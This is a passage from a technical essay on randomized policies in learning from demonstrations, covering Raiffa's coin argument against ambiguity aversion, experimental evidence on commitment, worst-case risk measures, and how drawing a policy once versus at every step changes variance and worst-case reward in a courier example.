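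- Raiffa assumes that the bettor will accept the result of the toss.

The second objection doesn't affect a learner that can choose any policy. Saito turns the first into a number δ between 0 and 1, unrelated to the δ in the learning guarantee. It measures how strongly a person believes that randomizing removes the uncertainty. The value of a lottery is δ times its worst case before the draw plus 1 − δ times its worst case after the draw. For the courier, the even mixture is therefore worth

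0.5δ + 0 × (1 − δ) = 0.5δ,

which exceeds route C's 0.4 only if δ is above 0.8. Saito regards both ways of evaluating the coin as legitimate and leaves the choice to the individual.

For a mixed policy, the situation can determine more than Saito's account suggests. If the customer's weights can't depend on the draw, the mixture's expected value is 0.5 for each possible w, and a δ below 1 understates it. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) observe that in the standard framework for modelling such choices, the unknown event implicitly resolves before the coin toss, which they consider sometimes too restrictive. Their criticism is relevant when the reward might still depend on the draw.

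The objection about commitment is harder to dismiss. Once the draw has picked route A, its worst case is 0, while a new draw would again have a worst case of 0.5. A designer who applies the worst-case rule will therefore want to draw again after every draw. Delage and colleagues call this a time inconsistency. They suggest handing the decision to a third party, agreeing to pay a penalty for any deviation, or announcing the strategy in advance.

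A program can reliably follow the policy it draws, but its supervisors may override the draw. Suppose the designer inspects the drawn policy and draws again whenever it is the fast route, because fast driving looks alarming. The courier then always takes route B, whose worst-case value is 0. A veto that favours some policies over others changes the probabilities, and the guarantee applies only to the original probabilities.

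Kuzmics and colleagues tested how people respond to Raiffa's argument. Some participants could choose only white, green or yellow. Others could also choose a coin bet, which the experimenter would carry out for them so they didn't have to commit to anything. Some groups first watched two short videos, one explaining that the coin wins half the time whichever ball comes out, and the other explaining that once the coin has landed, the odds are unknown whichever side comes up. The table gives the share of participants who bet on white.

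| | No videos | Both videos |
|---|---|---|
| No coin bet on offer | 45% | 58% |
| Coin bet on offer | 37% | 23% |

With both videos, 55% of the participants offered the coin bet chose it. Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that up to 35% of participants would like a randomizing device because they can't make a random choice and commit to it on their own. The 23% who still chose white had no good reason to under any of the usual models, even those in which timing matters, because a third party tossed the coin only after the balls were drawn from the urns.

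Each group had only 54 to 60 people. The difference between 58% and 23% is statistically significant, but Kuzmics and colleagues chose that comparison only after seeing the data. The rise from 45% to 58% could be due to chance. The experiment measures which arguments people find convincing, and a majority opinion doesn't show whether a coin protects anyone. But the experiment supports the view that commitment is a large part of the disagreement.

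Delage and colleagues agree with Raiffa and generalize his argument. In their rainbow urn game, a player names one of K colours, loses $1 if the drawn ball has that colour, and wins $1 otherwise. The proportions are unknown, so the worst case for any named colour is a certain loss of $1. A player who names a colour at random loses with probability 1/K whatever the urn contains. With ten colours, the expected gain is $0.80.

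They use this game to prove a result about a broad class of risk measures that guard against the worst distribution, subject to a mild continuity condition. For every measure in the class, there is some problem in which randomizing is strictly better than any fixed choice. They write that people who ignore lotteries may expose themselves to avoidable risks "and thus act irrationally". The theorem doesn't imply that a lottery helps in every problem. For example, the courier whose designer looks only at the worst half of outcomes does best with route C.

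One can also read the theorem as an argument against worst-case rules. A Bayesian would assign probabilities to the possible weights. If speed and quietness count equally on average, always taking A has an expected value of 0.5, the same as the mixture, so the coin adds nothing. But A's 0.5 depends on the assumed probabilities, whereas the mixture has an expected value of 0.5 under every allowed reward. Delage and colleagues don't object to rejecting worst-case criteria because of the time inconsistency. They argue only that people who use such criteria may lose performance by ignoring lotteries.

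Recent decision theory still allows randomized rules. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) lets the decision maker choose at random among decision rules, and adds the practical reason that randomizing can make a good rule easier to compute.

### Drawing once or at every step

Converting a mixture into one stochastic policy preserves its expected reward but can change how much the reward varies between runs. For example, in a two-step task without discounting, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. The mixture draws "always a" or "always b" with equal probability. The converted policy chooses between a and b with equal probability at each step.

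| Total reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, drawn once | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Converted policy | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |

The gap widens with the length of the task. Over n steps the variance is n²/4 for the mixture and n/4 for the converted policy. With 100 steps, both average 50, but the standard deviation is 50 for the mixture and 5 for the converted policy.

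Conversion can also increase the variance. Suppose the mixture draws "a then b" or "b then a", and the state includes the step number. Every run earns 1, so the variance is 0. The converted policy again flips a coin at each step, which raises the variance to 0.5.

In both examples, half of the converted policy's runs contain a sequence of actions that neither original policy would produce. This matters only if the reward depends on history that the state doesn't record, as it does for the customer who wants the same route every day. For example, if a and b are drugs that are safe alone but dangerous in succession, the mixture of "always a" and "always b" never gives a patient both, but the converted policy does in half of its two-day runs.

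The difference between a single run and the average also matters when the learner is meant to resemble the expert. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes objectives for infinitely many trials from those for a finite number. With ordinary rewards, a policy that is optimal for infinitely many trials is also optimal for a few, but this is not necessarily true in convex reinforcement learning, where the objective is a curved function of how often the policy visits each state, such as the distance to the expert's visit frequencies. The paper bounds the error from using the infinite-trial objective when the number of trials is finite, and gives examples in which that error is large.

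In the courier example, suppose the expert flips a coin every morning to choose between A and B, so its average features per day are (0.5, 0.5). The table compares four policies by their distance from this point, without discounting.

| Policy | Distance of its expected features | Typical distance in one run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| "Always A" or "always B", drawn once | 0 | 0.71 |
| Coin flip every morning | 0 | 0.07 |
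| A and B on alternate days | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In expectation, the mixture matches the expert exactly and does better than route C. But in any one run, it is five times as far from the expert as C is, and this distance shrinks only with more independent runs, not with more days. Pooling 100 runs, each with its own draw, reduces the typical distance to 0.07.

The reward guarantees of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire hold despite this gap. Reward is linear in the features, so the expected features determine the expected reward, however few runs there are. The gap matters when people judge the learner by whether one run looks like the expert's behaviour.

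### A worst-case reward for every run

A more cautious designer could prepare for the worst reward in each run separately. Huang and colleagues attribute this kind of planning to inverse reward design, which starts from a reward someone has written down, estimates which true rewards are likely, and plans cautiously against samples of them. They describe it as applying maximin planning to each step or trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one run), "maybe too pessimistically", whereas their own method applies a single reward to the whole task.

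The table shows how much the extra caution lowers the worst-case value in the courier example with two deliveries. It gives the total over both deliveries, without discounting, as the adversary chooses progressively later.

| Policy | Before the draw | After the draw | After each run | At each delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A twice or B twice, drawn once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip before each delivery | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
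| A, then B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C twice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An adversary that sees the drawn policy can't exploit the coin flips because it doesn't know how they will land, but one that chooses the reward after the run can. Half of the runs use the same route twice, and the adversary can make these worth 0. The other half use both routes and are worth 1, so the average is 0.5. This adversary can also exploit luck in the environment, such as which road happened to be clear, so it can make even a deterministic policy look bad.

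Planning for each run is also computationally harder. The average of the worst cases is no longer linear in the visits, so neither the usual planner nor the 2008 linear program can optimize it directly. A good policy may have to remember how much of each feature it has collected so far. For example, the courier must remember taking A first so that it takes B next.

The worst case in the last column is even harsher because the reward can change between deliveries. Taking A and then B earns 1 under every fixed reward in the allowed set, but it scores 0 here because the adversary can reward only quietness during the fast delivery and only speed during the quiet one. If the customer's preferences don't change between deliveries, a designer who plans for this worst case will choose C twice and give up 0.2 to guard against a change that can't happen.
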